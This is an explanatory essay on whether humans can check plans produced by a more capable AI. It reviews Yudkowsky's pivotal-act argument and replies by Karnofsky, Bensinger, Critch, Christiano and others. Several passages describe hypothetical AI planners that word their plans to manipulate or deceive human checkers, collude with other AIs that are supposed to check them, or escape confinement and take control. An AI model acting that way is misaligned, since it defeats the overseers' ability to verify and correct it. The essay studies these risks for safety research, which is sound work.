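# Can humans check the plans of a more capable AI? The argument about pivotal acts and the answers to it

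## What is a pivotal act, and what would it mean to check a plan for one?

Alignment is the task of building AI systems that pursue the goals their builders intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a system far more capable than people, and some researchers expect that such a system would kill everyone if it pursued the wrong goal.

An obvious safeguard is to have the AI write a plan and let people read it before anybody acts on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denied that this could work where it matters most in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of difficulties that he published in June 2022. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as able as people across most kinds of task. His denial concerns plans for what he calls a pivotal act, and much of the dispute depends on what counts as a pivotal act and what a reader of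 such a plan could hope to establish.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action that would prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky thinks one is needed because AI teams compete. A team that builds a weak, harmless AI does not stop a rival laboratory from ending the world six months later. So, in his view, the first team with a sufficiently powerful AI has to use it for something big enough to stop the other teams.

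His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. He imagines microscopic machines that find and burn every one. "I don't actually advocate doing that", he writes. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take, though it somewhat overstates the amount. He thinks some other act would be better, because machines operating in the open world would meet many complications, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. But every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that respectable people will discuss, so he prefers to argue about one he doesn't endorse. Anyone with a scheme for making AI safe can test it against the example by asking whether it would still work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world.

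The term has drifted since it came into circulation. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked it up from context and never read the original definition, which covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". That definition came with a warning against stretching it and with examples of where the line runs. Suppose an AI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, but the odds would have changed so much that the event counts as pivotal. Now suppose an AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. It would be extremely safe, and it does not count, because nobody has found a theorem whose proof would end the danger. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for acts that actually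 stop the other builders, and the narrow use is the one that his argument about checking needs. (MIRI, in its own edition of the list, writes "pivotal use" instead and keeps the passage nearly word for word.)

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is dangerous to aim for one decisive act. He uses the term "pivotal process" for a gradual effort by many parties that achieves the same safety without one.

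### What a check could establish

In this debate, a plan is what an AI proposes in order to reach a stated result. It can be a sequence of actions, or a design or piece of research for people to act on. The AI that produces the plan is the planner. For example, a plan could be a DNA sequence to send to a laboratory or the source code of a new AI.

Generating a plan means finding a solution, and verifying it means establishing that the proposed solution is good. Verification can be much easier than generation. Researchers took about thirty years to arrive at a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves, yet a child can verify one of its solutions by turning the faces and looking. But the child cannot verify in this way that no shorter solution exists. How hard a check is depends on the claim being checked, and "this plan has passed a check" can mean at least four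 different things.

A thirteenth-century craftsman given good drawings of an air conditioner could **follow each step** of building it, such as bending a pipe or sealing a joint. (The example is Yudkowsky's, though he uses it to make a narrower point.) The craftsman would not **understand why the plan works**, because he does not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. A modern engineer does understand this, but may still be unable to **predict all the plan's effects**. The engineers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons as coolants knew why their machines got cold, but did not foresee the damage to the ozone layer.

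People usually want a safety check to **rule out catastrophic effects**, which means establishing that certain outcomes will not happen, whatever else does. This can be much easier than predicting all of a plan's effects, which nobody has ever done for any plan. An electrician who fits a fuse can rule out an overheated cable without knowing what the household will plug in. A plan is checkable if people can detect its unacceptable consequences, alone or with tools, before anyone carries it out, even if they cannot foresee all its other effects.

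Yudkowsky's wording moves between these claims. He writes that people cannot see all the consequences of an AI's outputs, that they cannot tell by inspection whether the consequences will be good, and that they will not be competent to work out all the results of its actions. Yet he sets a low standard for success, since he would accept a powerful AI that carried out its pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a check would be worth having if it ruled out the worst outcomes with moderate confidence. People's inability to predict everything does not by itself show that they could not do this. To show that, he needs further premises about what the AI knows that people do not and about whether it is trying to fool them.

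### Why a plan can be hard to read

Some plans are hard to check simply because they are long. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and somebody asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of possible continuations. Any club player understands each move in the tree, so more readers or more time would help.

A short plan can be just as hard to understand if it uses concepts that people lack. A medieval mathematician, who had no concept of a derivative, would have understood little of a page of calculus, although a patient teacher might have explained the concept. Yudkowsky argues that an advanced AI would be even harder to understand, because its thoughts are not built from the concepts people use and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could look at them directly.

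The air conditioner is a different case because the craftsman has all the concepts he needs to describe it (pipe, air, cold) but lacks a fact about the world on which the design relies. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in 2012, in which an AI reports that a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot confirm that the protein folds into the shape the AI predicts. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has since narrowed that gap a good deal, so such facts need not stay unknown. But when a planner supplies a missing fact, people must either trust the planner or run an experiment, and they may be able to learn some facts about a world-scale act only by carrying it out.

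Real plans will mix these difficulties, but a missing fact is the most harmful because readers may not notice it. They may follow every line, think they understand the plan, and be wrong about what will happen. Readers faced with a tree of a billion branches or a term they don't understand at least know that they can't follow the plan.

### An AI that only proposes

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Holden Karnofsky, 2012) is the best-known early statement of the idea that an AI should propose and people should decide. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He complained that the institute took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent, acting in the world to maximise something. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does.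 It scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it, and Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky distinguished this tool from the "oracle AI" that people already discussed, which he took to be either a dangerous agent kept confined or an agent with a carefully built wish to be helpful. His tool has no wishes, so although it may misread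 a question and rank the wrong option first, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately.

He had heard several objections in conversation. One was that a self-improving AI must turn into an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that scoring options requires gathering data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that the tool can take its data as given and include further data collection among its suggestions. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He thought this called for security measures against reckless programmers, who would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either.

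One passage of the post fits poorly with the proposal. Karnofsky imagines that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the institute's formal argument for the safety of its AI's goals. He still puts the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. His confidence in tools therefore makes more sense if it rests on trying things out a little at a time, as a driver does by asking for another route when a road is closed. It can hardly rest on people's ability to judge something complicated by reading it. A plan for a pivotal act would offer few chances to try things out and adjust.

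Yudkowsky replied within months that an AI which only gives advice might turn out to be the best design, but that this was not obvious and such an AI would not avoid the hard problems. He then asked what each line of Karnofsky's program would have to contain. Google Maps searches selectively instead of scoring every possible route. A general planner would have to do the same, so its proposals would depend on which answers its search reaches easily as well as on how it scores them. It would also need a way to work out what the user wants, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a way to explain the result, and nobody had described any of these in enough detail to build.

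The chess tree and the cancer protein both come from this reply, as examples of true answers to "why?" that people cannot use. He supposed that after a dozen such answers, the users would tell the planner to prefer plans they can understand. But the planner would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. He illustrated this with a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the planner reports, with 99.999 per cent reliability, that he will soon die of it. The patient despairs and kills himself, so the disease is gone at no cost, and the report was accurate. That answer does well if the planner is scored on the accuracy of the user's beliefs, while scoring it on how things turn out gives it a reason to tell useful falsehoods.

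The story is contrived, and it is an objection only to a planner that searches through possible reports and chooses among them by their effects. Karnofsky's tool, as he described it, does not do this. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get a readable and faithful account of a very complicated plan without some search of that sort. He also admitted that he could not yet say precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

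He has been more right than Karnofsky about what developers would want to build. He pointed out that most software acts without human approval, because consulting a human isn't worth the trouble. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, for example, and a trading program places its own orders. Karnofsky could fairly answer that the first widely used general-purpose language models answered questions, but companies now let the same models operate computers as well.

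In the chapter "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools" of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the possible kinds of AI their usual names. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues its aims in the world on its own. A genie might have a preview, a description of what it will do that its owner can read before it acts. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary of the chapter for a reading group, Katja Grace wrote that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. According to her summary, ranking them by safety is harder than it looks, because an AI may depend on one person's judgement and because building a strong agent whose goals differ from people's is dangerous in itself. The genie still seems more dangerous than the oracle, and an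 owner who has to lock a genie away from the world might as well ask an oracle for blueprints instead.

Bostrom also thought that an oracle could be useful even if its goals were not its owner's. One reason, given in *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is that an untrustworthy oracle might supply answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, as with the child's Rubik's Cube. The hope of checking an AI's plans rests largely on plans being easy to verify in the same way. Bostrom was less enthusiastic than Karnofsky about tools, and wrote in *Superintelligence* that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent.

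Grace also doubted how much previews would help, even with an honest genie. The genie has to leave almost everything about the future out of a short conversation. If it understands its owner's values fairly well, its plan will contain nothing blatantly awful, and whatever would ruin the result will be in the details. The owner will notice those details only if the genie points them out, which it will do only if it already suspects that they matter. A preview can therefore help when the AI is unsure what its owner would think, but it is of little use when the AI is wrong about its owner's values and does not know how it is wrong.

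## Why would a world-changing plan be beyond human checking?

Grace's doubt about previews concerned an honest AI that is mistaken about what its owner wants. Yudkowsky makes a broader claim in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks that no plan is both big enough for a pivotal act and simple enough for people to approve safely after reading it. He spreads his reasons over five items of the list and never sets them out as one deduction, but they fit together like this:

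| | Claim | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI weak enough to be harmless is too weak to bring about a pivotal act. | 7 |
| 2 | A stronger AI searches options that people do not, and they cannot foresee them all. | 28 |
| 3 | Its outputs take effect through a world that people only partly know, so they cannot tell by inspection whether the consequences will be good. | 29 |
| 4 | A plan that people could not have made depends on facts about the world that they lack. | 30 |
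| 5 | People who lack the facts behind a design cannot see from the design why it works. | 36 |
| 6 | So no output of an AI is both checkable by people and enough for a pivotal act. | 30 |

### The premises

Yudkowsky defends the claim about weak AI, that "there are no pivotal weak acts", by considering why people would need an AI at all. If they knew of an act that would stop every other builder, and could carry it out themselves, they could do it today. They can't, because the people who oppose them are about as capable as they are. So they turn to a system that can work out things they were not close to working out, and such a system is no longer "passively safe", his term for something that is harmless because it is feeble, like a sponge. He rejects the suggestion of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue well about everything because, though "cool", it would not stop the other builders.

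This reasoning doesn't cover an AI that supplies labour instead of insight. People might know what to do and lack only the workers or the time to do it. They could then read the whole plan and find nothing unfamiliar in it.

Yudkowsky's claim about options contains two claims, which affect checking differently. The first is that people cannot look through all the possibilities the AI examined. A reader seldom needs to, because the plan is only one of those possibilities. Somebody approving a route to the airport can ignore the routes the computer discarded. The second is that people cannot foresee all the AI's options, which is a bigger problem for checking. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions in advance will leave some out. No plan for burning every GPU could list each move either, since the machines would meet situations that nobody had described, so whoever approved it would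 be approving a way of making decisions as much as a series of steps.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use "only after checking it". The second condition excludes outputs so harmless that nobody has to check them, which he has already dealt with under weak acts. His claim therefore covers only pivotal outputs that would be reckless to use unchecked but safe to use once they had passed. Because he claims that none exist, a single example would refute him.

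He allows that such a thing may be possible in principle, but in MIRI's edition of the list he writes that people are not on course to solve any difficulty on it in practice, in time, on the first attempt that matters.

### The thirteenth-century reader

Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century craftsman cannot see from the design of an air conditioner why the air comes out cold, because he lacks the physics. Suppose the drawings show a closed loop of copper pipe containing a fluid, with a pump that a water wheel can turn, one coil outdoors, another indoors, and a very narrow opening between them. The pump squeezes vapour, which makes it hot. The vapour gives up heat to the air in the outdoor coil and becomes liquid. The liquid's pressure drops as it passes through the narrow opening, so it boils at a low temperature and draws heat out of the indoor coil. Air from the room blows over this coil and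 comes out cold. The craftsman can confirm that the loop is closed and that the pump turns. But he would expect the machine to produce warmth, because the machinery he knows heats up from friction, and the drawings don't explain why this one cools the air.

He could still learn a good deal by building the machine in a barn. If he held his hand in front of it, he would feel the cold air without needing any theory. He would not know whether the fluid was poisonous, as several early refrigerants were. A caged bird in the barn might reveal the danger, but only if he had thought of leaks and the pipe leaked while the bird was there.

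He could also learn the missing law. The fire piston, a traditional tool in parts of Southeast Asia, is a small tube with a plunger that, when driven down hard, heats the trapped air enough to light tinder. A good craftsman could make one from a drawing, and after using it he would know that squeezing air heats it. A few more demonstrations would teach him most of what he needs to understand the air conditioner. Yudkowsky's statement is correct about what people can understand "from seeing that design", but it doesn't address what they could understand with a teacher and a workshop.

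Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that human minds are vulnerable to a superintelligence. People understand their own brains poorly, and brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, mania and afterimages. In a domain like that, he expects people to lose by methods they would not understand even while watching them, whereas a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. He concludes that confinement works only for relatively weak AIs, because "the human operators are not secure systems".

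The wording of a plan could manipulate the people checking it, which is a separate danger. Drawings of an air conditioner do nothing to the craftsman who studies them, but a planner that predicts its readers well can choose words that will sway them, and careful readers spend the most time on those words. The check could then fail even if the plan were about something simple. Yudkowsky supports this claim only by analogy, and of his examples only hypnosis works mainly through words, usually on people who have agreed to it.

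### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argued separately in April 2023 that the danger comes from plans themselves, whatever produced them, and does not require an AI that is an agent or has wishes. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a hard-to-reach state. His example is a world where somebody has invented fast-running whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain that thinks faster than the original.

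Some of the plans that could be written in a formal language would achieve a world-changing goal. Bensinger thinks that if someone drew one of those plans at random, weighted by length, and pressed a button to carry it out, the plan would very probably kill everyone.

He does not spell out the weighting. The usual scheme, from the mathematics of algorithmic information, gives a plan *p* that is ℓ(*p*) binary digits long a weight of 2^−ℓ(*p*), so that each extra digit halves the weight. The chance of drawing *p* is its weight divided by the total weight of all the plans that succeed:

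P(*p* | success) = 2^−ℓ(*p*) / Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*), summed over every successful plan *q*.

A random draw must favor some plans over others, because there are infinitely many possible plans and they can't all be equally likely. Capping the length and drawing evenly would mostly return the longest strings that happened to work, full of irrelevant material, because about half of all binary strings up to a given length have exactly that length.

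Weighting plans by length favours those that contain little beyond what success requires, and here success requires only that somebody gets an emulated brain. Suppose a clause that protects people adds 1,000 binary digits to a plan that would succeed with or without it. The version with the clause then has 2^1000 times less weight than the version without it, even if nobody has built any hostility into the draw.

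A plan can safely omit a rule about sparing people, though, if carrying it out would never endanger anyone, as with a bread recipe. So Bensinger's argument also depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources and removing whatever might interfere. He argues that brain emulation is so hard that reaching it usually takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. People's bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight that keep them alive, are resources. People are also potential threats to the plan, because they might build a rival AI with a different plan.

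Bensinger says that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes precautions such as securing control of everything nearby. This does not quite fit his own set-up, which has already excluded every plan that fails. A plan that works by luck therefore counts in full, and precautions would only make it longer. But precautions can matter in another way. Changing almost any detail of a lucky plan ruins it, so few versions of it remain among the plans that could be drawn. If a plan begins by securing control, many versions of it work, and together they may outweigh the lucky plan, though nobody has the numbers to tell whether they do.

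A short plan can also leave the thinking to people. "Pay ten thousand neuroscientists and wait" is brief and might work eventually. Bensinger describes a "superhumanly ambitious" goal, which presumably excludes anything people could achieve this way. If so, his conclusion holds only for goals that can't be reached by any plan that leaves the thinking to people.

Developers do not choose an AI's plans at random, so Bensinger adds an assumption about the systems they do build. He thinks machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like the random plan than like those of a civilisation of John von Neumanns (the mathematician, his model of human brilliance). He describes training as finding whatever performs the task. In his view, human plans seem tame because people share values and ways of thinking that depend on complicated machinery in the brain, which training does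 not reproduce. He makes the same case about systems that imitate people, since a program can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. He was not sure that systems like GPT could ever achieve brain emulation.

This assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument. A network trained on a vast amount of human writing, and on people's ratings of its answers, has already learned a great deal about what people would object to, so it does not start from a blank formal language in which every protection requires extra digits. Bensinger would answer that new science lies outside the training, so good behaviour on familiar tasks is poor evidence about behaviour on new science. He may be right, but that is a claim about how far training carries over to new tasks, and counting plans does not help establish it.

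Bensinger describes a plan about which people know only that it would work. Even if an AI's plans did resemble his random draw, people could learn more by reading them. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 successful plans are lethal, and a check passes every safe plan but also passes one lethal plan in 1,000. A plan that passes is then about as likely to be safe as lethal, which is roughly the standard Yudkowsky said he would accept. So the argument, if sound, shows how good the check has to be, but gives no reason to think people can't make one that good. A lethal plan from the random draw would also be unlikely to look harmless, because Bensinger selects plans for whether they succeed, not for how they read. But a planner that needs a person's approval has a reason to make its plan look harmless.

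### From unpredictable effects to an unsafe check

Yudkowsky writes in item 30 that people will not be competent to work out all the results of the AI's actions, and he concludes that they cannot check its output. This conclusion needs a further premise, because a safety check only has to rule out unacceptable results.

Most unforeseen effects of most plans are trivial, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the effects people miss are likely to be terrible. Bensinger's argument would provide one if AI systems really do resemble his random draw. Another reason would be that the planner is adversarial and chooses its output partly so that a harmful plan will pass the check. Yudkowsky raises this possibility when he says that nobody could vouch for all the effects of a plan by an unaligned human who was as smart as the person checking it and trying to fool that person.

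Checking can be useful even when the planner is more capable than the checker. Auditors examine the work of people as clever as themselves, some of whom are trying to fool them. An auditor does not foresee everything a dishonest treasurer might do, but she refuses to pass a payment that has no invoice. In the same way, people checking plans could reject any they did not follow, even a thousand good ones, so long as one good enough for the purpose got through. But auditors have learned what to look for from frauds that succeeded, which companies mostly survive. People could not learn this way from a mistake about a pivotal act, because they would not survive it.

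Another way to rule out a disaster is to limit what a system can do, so that it can't cause one whatever goes wrong inside it. Yudkowsky has to show that no pivotal act would work under such a limit. He has a good case for burning all GPUs. Machines that can find and destroy every GPU on Earth could destroy much else, and he argues in item 9 that the builders would have to run their AI under conditions where it could kill everybody. His case is weaker for a plan that consists of research or advice that people act on slowly.

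Finally, Yudkowsky's argument requires that nobody can try the plan out first. Item 29's point that the world is only partly known also applies to ordinary human work. Pharmacologists cannot tell from a molecule's formula whether it will make a good medicine, so they test it on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers. Yudkowsky answers that "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people would notice. Engineers could still test parts of the plan by sealing one of the machines in a chamber with a GPU and a mouse, but that would tell them little about what billions of the machines would do in the open.

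### From a plan nobody could find to a plan nobody can follow

Much of this argument concerns powerful plans in general, so a person could accept it and still hope for one unusual plan that is both powerful enough and readable. To rule that out, Yudkowsky relies on the claim about missing facts, which he makes about every pivotal act that people cannot carry out today. He argues that the AI will have figured out things that people don't know, at the very least that "some action sequence results in the world we want".

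That minimum is not enough for his purpose. The child with the Rubik's Cube also lacks a fact (which turns will solve it), but the solution shows those turns. A plan is uncheckable only if it depends on a missing fact that it does not reveal, like the behaviour of gases in the air conditioner.

People can also fail to find an idea for decades and then understand it at once. Yudkowsky himself gives an example in MIRI's edition. Each artificial neuron uses a formula to turn its input into an output, and for the first decades most networks used a complicated one, the sigmoid, which made them hard to train. Its replacement, ReLU, works much better and simply outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A schoolchild can follow this formula, but researchers took decades to discover it and spread it.

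In the same edition he imagines people getting a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work. He thinks they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. No one alive could have written that textbook, and it would be full of facts that people lack, yet he expects them to understand it well enough to use it in the hardest field he knows. If an AI handed over the same pages, they would be just as easy to understand, but people would have no assurance that the AI had written them to help.

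Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on more than the readers' ignorance. It would be enough if the planner were dishonest, because it could then teach its readers a false law along with the true ones. In item 31, Yudkowsky says that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive. He doesn't expect a second AI to solve this by checking the first, because he argues in item 35 that the two might cooperate. If the planner is honest, the facts would have to be too many to learn in the time available, or impossible to test before the act. He has elsewhere described a design for nanomachinery as megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and it is easy to believe that nobody could learn what all of them were for. It may also be impossible to test at a smaller scale how governments or crowds would respond to a sudden world-scale act.

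The LessWrong user lc disputed the claim about missing facts in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (April 2026), with an example from computer security. AI models were by then much better at security research than lc was. They could read the entire source code of a new application and try dozens of unusual cases before lc had started. Yet lc would have understood practically everything they did if they had narrated it. They often helped lc patch applications using only facts about them that lc already knew. Their advantage came from working fast and never getting tired or bored.

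This is one programmer's report about systems that, on Yudkowsky's view, were far too weak for a pivotal act, and it comes from a field where people can often confirm a result by running the attack. Still, it shows that an AI can be much better than a person at a task without relying on anything the person does not know. A commenter who was also sceptical of item 30 defended part of it. People could perhaps understand machines for burning GPUs in principle, the commenter wrote, but might need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not, for example, human beings or the AI's off-switch. That defence assumes that time is short, so it would be much weaker if the people doing the checking could make their rivals wait.

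### What eight researchers at DeepMind thought

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their opinions on the list in August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They spoke for themselves, not the company, and did not sign their comments. Item 28, on options that people cannot foresee, was among the items they agreed on most, while item 30 was among the most controversial.

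Nobody gave a reason for accepting item 28. The team's one-sentence summary of it, which some of them rated instead of the original, mentions only that a powerful AI searches where people don't and that people can't foresee all its options. Someone can easily believe this and still reject item 30, because they think people can judge the one option the AI presents. The team also widely agreed with item 36, again without comment, but their summary treats it as a point about containing an AI and doesn't mention whether people could follow its designs.

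Two people commented on item 29. One strongly agreed that nobody can tell what an output's consequences will be by inspecting it, and thought this mattered most where consequences are hard to observe or trace to their cause. There, people might not recognise the harm even after it had happened. The other mostly agreed, but suggested that people could evaluate the AI's reasoning instead of evaluating the consequences directly. This would help only if the reasoning they saw had actually produced the plan.

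The only two comments on item 30 came from people who disagreed with it. One wrote that verification is easier than generation, which is also the basis of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky. The other objected to thinking in terms of pivotal acts at all. Someone could hold either view without the other. A person who rejects pivotal acts might agree that nobody could check a plan for one, but deny that the world needs such a plan.

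The responses to item 7 depend heavily on what a pivotal act has to achieve. One person agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts if the term means a single, powerful, "gameboard-flipping action". Another agreed if the aim is to stop any other AGI from ever coming into existence, and a third agreed with caveats about cooperation. The one person who disagreed thought the problem might have engineering solutions that need no highly agentic general AI, and perhaps no AI at all.

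The ratings are a rough guide to what the team believed. The team noted that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and that it would have been better to score agreement and importance separately. The person who ran the survey later guessed that the team's opinion had stayed about the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement, but had not repeated the survey. The team also listed the questions behind its sharpest disagreements, and the first was how powerful a system or plan needs to be to save the world.

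## Does ending the danger from AI require a plan that people cannot follow?

Yudkowsky's argument about checking applies only to plans above a certain level of power, so it matters how powerful a plan must be to end the danger. If people could end it with a plan they understood, they would not need to use one they couldn't check. Several of his critics think he overestimates the power required because he is looking for a single act that would be enough by itself.

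### Many parties instead of one act

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other builder. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he takes this as a reason not to encourage any single actor to try. His example of a safer world has an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed this system on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, and he doesn't predict that the parties would cooperate.

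Critch had made his case against pivotal acts shortly before, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Much of it concerns the years when a laboratory is still preparing for such an act. He argues that a laboratory planning to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people willing to sabotage other companies. These people will get on badly with outsiders and, as the team grows, with each other. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Competitors will hear of the plan, perhaps from former staff, and fear will make them race harder. Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AI that kills everyone, but he denies that the laboratory itself has to stop them. Well before it has an AGI, it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could help to regulate the technology.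 He even wants humanity to have devices that destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies are not the ones planning to build them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He cited gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, even though governments had seen frightening results and had plenty of ideas for rules. That should have been an easier case than AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the research. Wentworth thought a laboratory acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the reactions Critch described. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the years of preparation for it.

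Neither of them offered a way to estimate the odds. Another commenter raised a problem that makes acting alone look harder than Wentworth supposed. If a laboratory destroyed the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories. To make the act last, the laboratory would have to hold off their armies and then more or less govern the world. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones, though he thought AI-written propaganda might do this without provoking governments.

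Yudkowsky replied to Critch's proposal for an immune system by asking whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software to make it secure, who would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. Other readers filled in some of its details. One believed that pulse weapons of this kind still need explosives to set them off, so a false alarm might mean firing something very like a missile into another country.

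A plan made by people may also contain a part they cannot check, such as the detector in the immune system. A satellite controller with fixed code and few inputs can be extremely hard to attack, but a detector of rogue AIs would have to take in data from everywhere, interpret it in complicated ways and accept frequent updates, and a clever AI could exploit each of these. If people needed an AI to design a good enough detector, they would again have to judge a design they could not have produced. They would still be in a better position than if they were approving a single act, because they could test the detector on AIs deliberately trained to misbehave and install the pulse devices in one country before the next. Critch argues that a process is safer partly because it doesn't have to change the whole world at once.

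A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* wanted to search for both pivotal acts and pivotal processes, then choose whichever was most likely to work. That seems like the right way to search. The commenter also thought humanity's current course had a negligible chance of ending well, and anyone who believes that will accept much more danger from an act than Critch would.

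### Does any contribution have to be decisive?

Christiano rejects the search for a decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI can do, and by using up the "free energy" (opportunities that nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. If aligned systems have already fixed most of the internet's security holes and taken most of the profitable work, a hostile AI that arrives later will find less to exploit.

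Christiano also thinks a pivotal act would take far more power than its purpose requires. A laboratory strong enough to make every country limit its computers could also make them do anything else, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He expects ordinary policy work to have better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity overall, but he isn't optimistic about politics. An agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he thought humanity had an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

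Yudkowsky answers that time is limited. In items 4 to 6 of MIRI's edition of his list, he argues that GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to do it too. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would gain the same ability later with less computing power. Restraint therefore only delays the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He therefore thinks the leader must carry out a pivotal act while there are still only a few developers, and not just build something safe and weak.

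Part of this disagreement is about how yearly risks add up. Let *r*₁ be the chance of catastrophe in the first year, *r*₂ the chance in the second if the world survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

If the yearly risk stays at 10 per cent, the world has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and about half a per cent of lasting fifty. A measure that halves the yearly risk once, to 5 per cent, raises the fifty-year chance to only about 8 per cent. This is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind when he says that weak measures don't solve the problem. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and each year's work halves it, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 per cent, even though no single year's work is decisive.

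These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Christiano's argument requires the risk to keep falling even as more developers become able to build dangerous systems. That can happen only if the world gets harder to destroy. Yudkowsky usually describes an AI with nanotechnology attacking a world much like today's. Christiano thinks this will not happen, because by the time any AI can build such things, earlier ones will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. A later AI would then face defenders with better technology than its own. But if attacking stays much easier than defending, that technology may not save them, and each new developer adds to the risk of disaster.

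The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act" and prefers to call it an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. Her term leaves open what form the protection would take and is less likely to start a political argument. She still thinks people need an aligned AI capable enough to serve in such a system, so she keeps more of Yudkowsky's requirement than Christiano does. She hopes for an AI that has learned what people value, whereas Yudkowsky's example assumes one that accepts correction and carries out a task. If her approach worked, people would trust the system because of how they had built the AI, and would not need to approve each of its actions.

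### How much is long-range planning worth?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted that strategies beyond human comprehension would be worth much. They expected AI to surpass people in many technical fields and accepted for the sake of argument that somebody would build an AI that pursues goals over years. They divided work according to when people can judge it. They called designing a bridge or writing software a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its merits once the design is finished. Nobody can judge a strategy for enriching a country over a generation until the country has followed it.

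Barak and Edelman argue that AIs could take control from people only if, in several key fields, AIs with long-term goals were much more useful than AIs without them. Otherwise people could keep up by using AIs with only short-term goals as their engineers and advisers. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

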